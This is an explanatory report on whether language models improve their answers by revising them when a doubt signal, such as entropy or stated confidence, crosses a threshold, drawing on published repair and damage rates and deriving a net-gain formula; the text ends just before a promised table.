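# Does uncertainty-triggered revision improve language model answers?

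## What is uncertainty-triggered revision?

Uncertainty-triggered revision is a method in which a large language model revisits an answer only when some measurement suggests the answer may be wrong. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinarily, it answers a question in a single pass and the user receives the result. Under a triggered policy, the system first checks this *initial answer* by computing a *doubt signal*, a number or statement from the model that should track how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the signal crosses a threshold, the model reconsiders, tries again or calls a tool such as a search engine. Otherwise, the user receives the initial answer.

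Revising an answer takes extra computation. It can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so revising every answer can lower accuracy. The trigger is meant to limit revision to answers that would benefit from it.

Uncertainty-triggered revision combines research on whether models can judge their own answers with research on having models revise them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models of up to 52 billion parameters whether their own answers were true. The probability a large model put on "true" helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model answer, write feedback on its answer and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. This improved dialogue and code, but GPT-4's score in mathematics only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Models had trouble noticing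 mathematical errors, and in 94% of the mathematics cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model write a note on each failed attempt and use the notes in the next one. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, they identified failed attempts by comparing them with the correct answer. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer, so uncertainty-triggered revision uses a signal of the model's doubt instead.

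### One question from start to finish

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, describes a policy simple enough to follow by hand. The model is DeepSeek-v3.2 and the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of professional and graduate-level exam questions with ten options each. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model answers C, with a probability of 0.7 on C and 0.1 on each of three other options. The system measures how widely the probability spreads over the options by computing the entropy:

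H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × (0.1 × 2.303) ≈ 0.94

Entropy is zero when one option holds all the probability and reaches ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten options are equally likely. Sun's rule starts a second pass if the entropy exceeds 0.8 or if the top option has a probability below 0.6. Here the top option has a probability of 0.7, but the entropy is above 0.8, so the system starts a second pass. It sends the question again with the previous answer and an instruction saying that the first attempt showed high uncertainty and that the model should discard it and work from first principles. The instruction doesn't indicate whether C was wrong. If the model now answers F, the system takes F as the final answer without checking whether it is better than C.

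Sun tested this rule on 12,032 questions, and it triggered revision on 7,347 of them. Only 4,726 of the initial answers were wrong, so the rule must have triggered revision of at least 2,621 right answers, more than a third of all right answers. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (1.567 against 0.845), but the average for right answers was also above the threshold.

### Signal, trigger and action

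Such a policy has three parts, a signal, a trigger and an action, and each can work while another fails. The signal has to differ between right and wrong answers. The trigger, the rule that turns the signal into a decision, needs a sensible threshold. The action has to turn wrong answers into right ones. In *Confidence as Control*, a survey of systems that act on confidence, Li, Zhou and colleagues make much the same distinctions and treat the threshold as only one of several ways to turn a score into a decision.

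A trigger's *catch rate* is the share of wrong initial answers that set it off, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of right initial answers that do. Loosening the threshold can only raise both rates. When Sun tried sixteen combinations of thresholds, the share of questions that got a second pass ranged from 52.8% to 76.3%. A trigger can also act before the answer is finished. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) pauses the model mid-reasoning when a running measure of confidence drops below a threshold, prompts it to critique and correct the partial text, and then lets it continue from the corrected version. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a 2026 survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, describes a code-generation method that measures uncertainty at the start of each new line and switches on step-by-step reasoning only where uncertainty is high.

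The actions differ mainly in what the model has to go on the second time:

- It can reconsider with the initial answer in view, which is *revision* in the strict sense. Where it receives nothing new from outside itself, the revision is *intrinsic*.
- It can retry from scratch, without seeing the first attempt.
- It can search or call a tool and answer again with the result.
- It can check the answer against outside evidence, for instance by running a program on test cases.

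Search results and test results are *outside feedback*, information the model did not produce. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, classifies self-correction mainly by whether the feedback comes from outside the model. It concludes that the bottleneck is producing reliable feedback, not using it to rewrite the answer.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested separately whether models signal uncertainty when they make a mistake and whether they act on such a signal. Four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step and wrote a confidence percentage after each step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in each failed solution. At that step, mean confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1%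 and 99.9%, depending on the model. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the most responsive of the four, confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of the errors, so the signal was close to useless. Theron then replaced the percentage at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue. The models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than with an inserted 95%, which shows that they could act on doubt supplied from outside. But a false alarm, with 10% inserted after a correct step, cut the share of problems solved by as much as 22.8 points.

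### How systems measure doubt

The signals that need the least computation use probabilities that the model computes anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the *probability of the sequence*. This product shrinks with every added token, so a common remedy is to average the logarithms instead. *Entropy*, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, works on free text as well as on lettered options. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) averages the entropy over possible next tokens across up to twenty token positions. In free text, however, the probabilities may be split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which reflects a choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact.

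With *stated confidence*, the system prompts the model to rate its confidence instead of using its output probabilities. The model replies with a percentage, a mark out of ten or a phrase such as "fairly confident".

A related method uses the probability the model assigns to a reply instead of the reply's wording. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and use the probability of "(A)", which they call *P(True)*. With a yes/no prompt, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum for "Yes" and "No", so 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give 0.75. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant for cases where the probabilities are unavailable, which asks the same question several times and counts how often the reply is "True". Kadavath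 and colleagues also found that the model judged short answers better after seeing five of its own attempts at the question, but long answers such as programs benefited less.

Using *disagreement among samples* to measure uncertainty assumes that a model's answers to the same question vary more when the model is uncertain. The medical study with the linear probes uses random sampling to draw three extra answers and records the fraction that match the model's default answer. Exact matching works for answers that are numbers or letters. For sentences, *semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning and then computes the entropy over the groups, so two wordings of the same fact count as agreement.

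The last kind of signal is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) as input. To build one, researchers label many answers as right or wrong and train the classifier to predict the label. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this using logistic regression on activations from 3,000 trivia questions, with a separate probe for each layer and token position.

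| Doubt signal | What it needs from the model | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|
| Token or sequence probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Entropy over options or tokens | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one short call |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text only in the counting variant | One short call, or several |
| Disagreement among samples | Text only; standard semantic entropy also uses token probabilities | Several full answers |
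| Probe | Internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | None once trained |

The choice of uncertainty method often depends on how much access the model allows. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, point out that many mainstream models are available only through interfaces that hide probabilities and activations. They compared 24 methods that need only text, and none was best in every setting. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, also tested methods that use the model's internals, but the two methods with the best overall results compare sampled answers with one another. These two methods may not save computation, since generating the samples may take more of it than the revision they are meant to limit.

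Probes take little compute to run and often do better than stated confidence, as *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found in all three domains it tested. It is less clear how much they add to simpler measurements. Solution length is one such measurement, because long solutions go wrong more often than short ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in the reasoning, activations add little to length, token confidence and question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions. They still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

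### Ranking and calibration

Researchers mostly compare signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Theron's stated confidences scored between 0.500 and 0.561 in comparisons between steps at the same position in a solution. For factual questions, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find that published values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

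*Calibration* is a different property. A signal is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers.

A signal can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold is useful because the trigger will fire on every answer or on none. A model that attached 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two values would catch every error. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a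 milder case in real models, whose confidence ranked answers well but differed widely from their actual accuracy. Ranking therefore matters more than calibration for a trigger. Calibration matters when someone wants to set a threshold in advance by taking confidence values at face value, or to use the same threshold on another task.

An uncertainty signal with a respectable AUROC still flags many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 for a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. They had to discard 52% of the correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A trigger at that threshold would send the same correct answers to revision.

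How well a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones can also depend on when it is measured. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.500 beforehand to 0.791 afterwards, but the gain for factual recall was modest. A system that makes its search decision before generating an initial answer may have to rely on the less reliable estimate made beforehand.

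### Four outcomes and two fixed policies

Revision can leave a right answer right or make it wrong, and it can make a wrong answer right or leave it wrong. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong initial answers that revision makes right, and the *damage rate* is the share of right initial answers that it makes wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted all four outcomes for open-weight models that revised every answer without outside feedback. This report discusses two of those settings, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

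| | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 2,762 | 186 |
| Right becomes wrong | 159 | 44 |
| Wrong becomes right | 122 | 381 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 227 | 708 |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Accuracy before revision | 89.3% | 17.4% |
| Accuracy after revision | 88.2% | 43.0% |

The two models repair wrong answers at the same rate, but the smaller model damages its right answers more than three times as often as the larger one. The smaller model still gains 25 points, while the larger model loses one, because the smaller model had few right answers to damage.

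The last two rows are also the scores of the two fixed policies that a trigger has to beat. *Never-revise* keeps every initial answer, and *always-revise* accepts every revision. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, treat them as the two ends of a scale, with every threshold in between. Since this kind of trigger only chooses between the initial and revised answers, researchers can record one run in which the model revises everything, then score any threshold on the stored results. On BoolQ, a perfect trigger that fired only on the 122 repairable answers would bring the larger model's score to 93.1%.

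Selective revision needs to be compared with both never revising and always revising. Suppose a coin toss decided which of the smaller model's GSM8K answers to revise. Accuracy would rise on average from 17.4% to about 30%, half the net gain from always revising, which would reach 43%. Compared only with never revising, this would look like a success for selective revision, even though a coin toss carries no information about which answers are wrong.

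## What happens when a model revises every answer without outside help?

Self-Refine, Reflexion and similar methods from 2023 appeared to improve answers through revision. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of the experiments behind these methods without outside feedback, and accuracy fell in almost every case.

The test questions were 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,221 five-option questions from CommonSenseQA and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all of them. The other models answered a random 200 from each of the two larger sets, to keep costs down. Each round of revision took two more calls to the model, one to find problems with its previous answer and one to improve the answer based on those problems. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 received a more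 balanced review prompt, which told them to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect.

The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the revision as soon as the model was right.

| Model | Task | Before revision | After one round | After two rounds | Stopped by correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
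| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
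| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Llama-2 lost more than 25 points on both tasks. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less, and with 200 questions, a one-point loss is only two questions. Huang and colleagues also tried two other review prompts on these two models. With the better one, which told the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer question right on each task than it had initially. So revision didn't help GPT-4-Turbo in this experiment, but there is little evidence that it did harm.

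GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its GSM8K answers through both rounds. When it did change an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than a wrong one right. It changed answers more often on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to be somewhat relevant to the question. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) later ran the same prompts on GPT-3.5 and counted the changes on CommonSenseQA. One round turned 149 of 927 right answers wrong (16.1%) and 32 of 294 wrong answers right (10.9%). Accuracy fell to 66.3%, compared with 38.1% in the earlier experiment, so the size of the loss isn't stable even for nominally the same model.

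Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's inability to judge its own reasoning. If the first prompt is good, the initial answer is already the model's best reply to it. Asking the model to look for problems adds no information about the question, but it can push the model towards a different answer.

### Why earlier studies found improvements

Some earlier studies, including Reflexion, had used correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues got the same kind of gain when they did this, as the last column of the table shows. The correct answers served as a perfect trigger because the model revised every wrong answer and no right ones, so revision could not lower accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also succeed this way by elimination. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong CommonSenseQA answers in up to two rounds, but guessing at random among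 the options it had not yet tried would have corrected 50%.

In one test of Self-Refine, the method of Madaan and colleagues, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that every concept was required. The review step then asked the model which concepts were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5, revision raised the coverage of concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before revision and fell to 75.1% after it.

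Revision also takes more computation than a single answer, so it should be compared with other methods that use as much. Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. They compared it with *self-consistency*, or majority voting, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate among three copies reached 83.2% after six responses and 83.0% after nine, while majority voting reached 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. The comparison suggests that debate improved on a single answer because it produced several answers to choose from, not because the copies criticised one another.

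### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues turned objections like these into requirements for experiments. They call a method unrealistic if it uses information that a real application would not have, such as the correct answer. They call a realistic test unfair if the initial answer is not the best the model could have given with the information and tools available during revision. A study that claims a model can correct itself has to avoid both faults. A study that claims revision is the best method has to compare the final answers with those from strong alternatives, such as majority voting, but it doesn't need strong initial answers.

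By this standard, their survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their own answers on general tasks. It found that revision works when the model has reliable outside feedback or has been trained to revise on a large amount of data. Prompting alone can also work on tasks that are unusually well suited to revision, such as those whose answers break into parts the model can check separately. Self-correction depends on errors being easier to recognise than to avoid, which is plausible on such tasks.

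### The case for neutral prompts

Liu and colleagues make the strongest case that intrinsic revision works. They argue that the earlier losses came from biased prompts and from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

Asking a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When asked to find problems, it notes that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When the neutral prompt instead asks it to verify whether its response is the most appropriate answer and then answer the original question, GPT-3.5 keeps "field".

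They also show mathematically why pressure to change answers is harmful. Suppose a model is right on a share λ of questions with k options each, and a prompt makes it switch a share h of its answers at random. Then:

loss from right answers = hλ

gain from wrong answers = h(1 − λ)/(k − 1)

Switching answers at random loses more accuracy than it gains whenever the model's accuracy, λ, is above 1/k, the accuracy of guessing among k options. For example, a model with 76% accuracy on five-option questions that switches 10% of its answers loses 7.6 percentage points from correct answers it changes and gains 0.6 from wrong answers it corrects.

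Liu and colleagues tested four models on six datasets. At temperature zero, the neutral prompts raised each model's average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, while the prompts that asked the model to look for problems lowered it for three of the four. The first two objections don't apply to this result, because no correct answers guided the revision and the first prompt, which was the same as in the earlier experiment, already asked for reasoning.

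However, the gains are small because the model keeps nearly all its answers when given the neutral prompt. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and 12 wrong answers to right ones, a net gain of one question in 1,221. Across all six datasets, its net gain works out to about 38 questions in 3,500, and 16 of those 38 came from the 100 HotpotQA questions.

The objection about compute also remains. A neutral revision takes three calls and raised GPT-3.5's GSM8K score from 77.6% to 77.9%. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote over three GPT-3.5 answers raised the score on the same dataset by 5.8 points. The versions and settings differed, but the gap is large.

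Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that revision may help by adding reasoning. They removed the request for reasoning from the first prompt, then had GPT-3.5 give its reasons during revision before judging the answer. Accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score GPT-3.5 got when the first prompt asked for reasoning and no revision followed.

A follow-up test on the Qwen 2.5 models produced much larger gains. The 14-billion-parameter version's average accuracy over three datasets rose from 73.7% to 85.4%. But before revision, this model scored only 74.5% on GSM8K, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.2%. The larger model is unlikely to reason so much worse, so the revision may have fixed incomplete or badly formatted answers rather than errors in reasoning.

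The evidence on temperature is mixed. With neutral prompts on CommonSenseQA, revision lowered GPT-3.5's score by 1.9 points at a temperature of 1. It raised GPT-4's score by 3.5 points at a temperature of zero and hardly changed it at most other temperatures. But GPT-4's initial score at zero was unusually low, and its revised score of 84.5% was below the 86.5% it reached without revision at a temperature of 0.3. High temperature can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 scored lower after revision in the 2023 experiment, because both ran at zero.

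Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, found that repeated rounds of revision without outside help improved question answering until the score levelled off. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied models including GPT-4o, o1 and Llama-3.1-8B and found that revision could make models waver in both their intermediate and final answers. They attribute failures on simple factual questions to bias from the prompt, and failures on complex tasks to patterns that resemble human cognitive biases. One of their two remedies was to repeat the question. Its success suggests that a request for revision can draw the model's output away from the original question.

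### Larger gains on a newer benchmark

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found larger gains with their benchmark, CorrectBench. They tested four intrinsic methods: RCI, CoVe, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion without outside tools. Each was tested on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. RCI asks the model to find problems with its answer and then improve the answer, much as in the 2023 experiment. CoVe has the model write and answer questions that check its draft.

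The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. GPQA contains difficult science questions, AQUA and MATH contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | RCI | CoVe | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 83.3 | 79.7 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 69.5 |
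| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.9 |
| GPQA | 18.6 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 92.0 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 67.6 |
| AQUA | 61.2 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| MATH | 75.1 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 65.0 |
| HumanEval | 72.7 | 60.1 | 67.5 | 77.0 | not tested | not tested |

The results depend heavily on the method. Self-Refine beat the plain prompt on all six of its datasets, and CoVe did so on six of seven. RCI scored higher than the plain prompt on three datasets and lower on four, even though its first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the plain prompt did not. Reflexion scored at least ten points lower on five of its six datasets, but Tie and colleagues point out that it was designed to work with outside tools.

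The gains were largest on GPQA, but they are also the hardest to interpret. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the plain prompt averaged only 18.6%. Many initial answers may therefore have failed because of their format or another fault unrelated to reasoning, which a second pass could have fixed.

Tie and colleagues conclude that prompting for step-by-step reasoning offers a good balance between accuracy and compute. This holds on GSM8K, where the step-by-step prompt matched CoVe and Self-Refine with a single call. But on five of the seven datasets it scored below the plain prompt. The two prompts may not differ much in practice, since the paper's sample answer to the plain prompt also works through the problem in numbered steps. In a separate comparison of token use on 150 MATH problems, CoVe scored 75.0% with an average of 2,019 tokens, and the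 step-by-step prompt scored 69.5% with 1,804. CoVe therefore had an advantage at a similar length, though the study did not test either against majority voting.

They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's revisions with CoVe. Over three datasets, Claude corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. These are good rates, but the initial answers came from several models, and Claude may correct other models' errors more easily than its own.

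### Why answers that are easy to check are different

The same revision method can help on one task and hurt on another. In the CorrectBench averages, CoVe raised scores by almost 19 points on GPQA but lowered them by 1.4 points on CommonSenseQA. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that revision is more useful when the model can check its answer against explicit constraints.

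Their clearest example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The model receives a formula made of clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A small formula might contain these three clauses:

(x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₃), (not x₂ or not x₃)

If the model sets all three variables to true, the first two clauses hold and the third fails. The model can find this error just by reading the clauses one at a time, and the failed clause shows what to change. Setting x₂ to false satisfies all three. Finding a solution to a long formula may take an enormous search, but checking one still only requires reading each clause. A right answer also passes every check, so there is little reason to change it. Most open reasoning questions have no such check, so the model has to solve the problem again to find out whether its answer was right.

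The next table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The rates are calculated from the changes that Stav and colleagues counted. Each cell gives the repair rate, then the damage rate.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
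| Mistral Large 2512 | 49.7% / 6.1% | 11.8% / 35.1% | 9.9% / 63.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.7% / 0% | 19.6% / 37.9% | 12.4% / 77.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.1% / 0.5% | 11.5% / 8.3% | 17.3% / 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57.5% / 0.7% | 26.7% / 23.2% | 18.6% / 51.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 for HLE) | 100% / 0% | 25.0% / 3.5% | 16.0% / 27.3% |

On SAT, revision corrected about half or more of the wrong answers and made very few right ones wrong. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku's from 75.6% to 93.6%. But on HLE, Claude Haiku changed more than three quarters of its right answers. Its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, because 89% of its initial answers were wrong. This pattern is closer to guessing again than to correcting mistakes, and with 200 questions the increase was not statistically significant.

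To test the explanation more widely, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to check answers in each of BBEH's 23 sub-tasks. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision, where 1 would mean identical orderings. There were clear exceptions. Logic puzzles of the "who lives in which house" kind gained the most, 16.2 points, but scored only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking. A bracket-matching task was rated easiest to check, at 83, but gained only 3.1 points. The amount of reasoning a task required also predicted the gain, with a correlation of 0.54.

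These experiments used no correct answers to guide revision, but the other two objections still partly apply. The SAT revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. For BBEH questions without options, the first prompt described the model as a short-answer engine and requested an exact string or number. The model then wrote a separate critique before revising. Some of the gain may therefore have come from reasoning that a better first prompt would have produced. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no information about the task, but this doesn't ensure that the initial answers were as good as possible. They also left the comparison with majority voting for future work.

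Claude Haiku clearly revised too much in a test using Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue that should lead another to certain words. It replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved, so frequent changes aren't always harmful. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones as separate abilities. A model that is more inclined to revise may get better at correcting wrong answers but worse at keeping right ones.

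### Stronger and newer models

Revision only slightly changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the tests by Stav and colleagues. The model improved from 97% to 100% on SAT and from 84.0% to 85.1% on the BBEH multiple-choice questions. A strong model has fewer errors to fix, and it may already correct itself while it reasons. Tie and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V3, which started with some of the highest scores in their benchmark, stayed close to those scores after revision.

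Few results cover the strongest models of 2026. The newest models in these experiments are smaller or preview versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and much of the evidence for and against intrinsic revision still comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is partly because access is limited. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures whether models recover from errors that researchers insert at the start of their answers, and researchers can't do this with most closed models. Ordinary revision prompts need no special access, so researchers could repeat the 2023 experiment on current models.

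## When can a trigger raise accuracy?

A trigger prevents some of the damage that revision does, but also some of the repairs. Whether it raises accuracy depends on the model's initial accuracy, the repair and damage rates of its revisions, and the trigger's catch and false alarm rates.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Revision corrects 30% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right ones wrong. If the model revises every answer, it corrects 60 of the 200 wrong answers and makes 80 of the 800 right ones wrong. It ends with 780 right answers, 20 fewer than before.

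If we add a trigger with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, it sends 140 wrong answers and 160 right answers to revision. The model repairs 42 of the 140 and damages 16 of the 160, so it finishes with 826 right answers, a gain of 26, even though more than half of the revised answers were already right.

### The net gain

In words, the calculation is:

net gain = (share wrong × catch rate × repair rate) − (share right × false alarm rate × damage rate)

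With A for initial accuracy, C for the catch rate, F for the false alarm rate, r for the repair rate and d for the damage rate, this becomes:

G = (1 − A)Cr − AFd

In the example, G = 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.026, or 26 questions in 1,000. C and F both equal 1 when the model always revises and 0 when it never does. Chen and colleagues use this formula for triggered revision, and *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for correcting claims about chemistry.

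Because the catch rate and the repair rate multiply, a better detector helps little if the model can't fix the errors the detector catches. The chemistry paper gives the example of an obscure fact that a model never learned. A detector may flag the error every time, but without a reference to consult, the model will almost never produce the right answer. In the worked example, even a perfect trigger, which fires on all 200 wrong answers and no right ones, would add only 60 correct answers.

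### The break-even condition

The net gain is positive when:

C / F > Ad / ((1 − A)r)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.08 / 0.06, or about 1.33, so wrong answers must set off the trigger at least 1.33 times as often as right answers do. They set it off 3.5 times as often.

The right-hand side is also the number of answers damaged in an always-revise run divided by the number repaired. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, where Zhang counted 159 damaged answers and 122 repaired ones, it is 1.30. Chen and colleagues use a much harsher invented case, with an initial accuracy of 70%, a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 90%. The required ratio is then 5.25. (Their paper prints 2.10, which leaves out the repair rate.)

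There is another way to write the condition that makes the choice between policies easier to see. Take any group of answers of which a share a is right. Revising the whole group helps if (1 − a)r is greater than ad, which means:

a < r / (r + d)

With the example's rates, the break-even accuracy is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, so revising every answer raises accuracy only if the model starts below that. Using a trigger is more accurate than never revising if fewer than 75% of the answers it flags are right (53% in the example). It is more accurate than always revising if more than 75% of the answers it doesn't flag are right (91% in the example).

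The table uses the same four rates and varies only the initial number of right answers. Each entry is the change in right answers per 1,000 questions.

| Right at the start | Always revise | Example trigger | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +100 | +95 | +150 |
| 600 | +60 | +72 | +120 |
| 800 | −20 | +26 | +60 |
| 900 | −60 | +3 | +30 |
| 950 | −80 | −8.5 | +15 |

When 500 answers are initially correct, the trigger is less accurate than always revising. Only 73% of the answers it leaves alone are right, so revising those too would raise accuracy. The example trigger beats both always revising and never revising only when initial accuracy is between about 53% and 91%.

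A well-calibrated signal makes the threshold easy to choose. If the repair and damage rates are the same at every level of confidence, the system should revise each answer that has less than a 75% chance of being right.

### Why stronger models are harder to help

When 950 of the 1,000 answers are right at the start, the trigger still catches 70% of the errors, but that is only 35 answers, and it also fires on 190 right ones. On average, the model repairs 10.5 answers and damages 19, for a net loss of 8.5. The required ratio rises from 1.33 to 6.33, although the trigger and the revisions are no worse than before.

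Revising every answer is riskier when a model is already accurate, because there are more right answers to damage for each wrong one to repair. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this ratio, A / (1 − A) for accuracy A, rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, revising every answer lowers accuracy if more than 1/19 (about 5.3%) of the right answers become wrong, even if the model repairs every error.

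GPT-4's result on GSM8K, from the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, was close to this limit. One round of revision reduced its right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich calculates that GPT-4 must have damaged between 8 and 17 answers and repaired between 0 and 9. The published accuracies are consistent with any repair rate from 0 to 100%, so working out how good a trigger would have to be requires counts of the changes in each direction.

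Yang and colleagues estimated both rates for 11 models. They asked each question again after the initial answer. On GSM8K, they sampled each question ten times for open models and three times for closed ones. The table shows five of the models on GSM8K. Always-revise raises accuracy when the ratio of repair to damage exceeds A / (1 − A).

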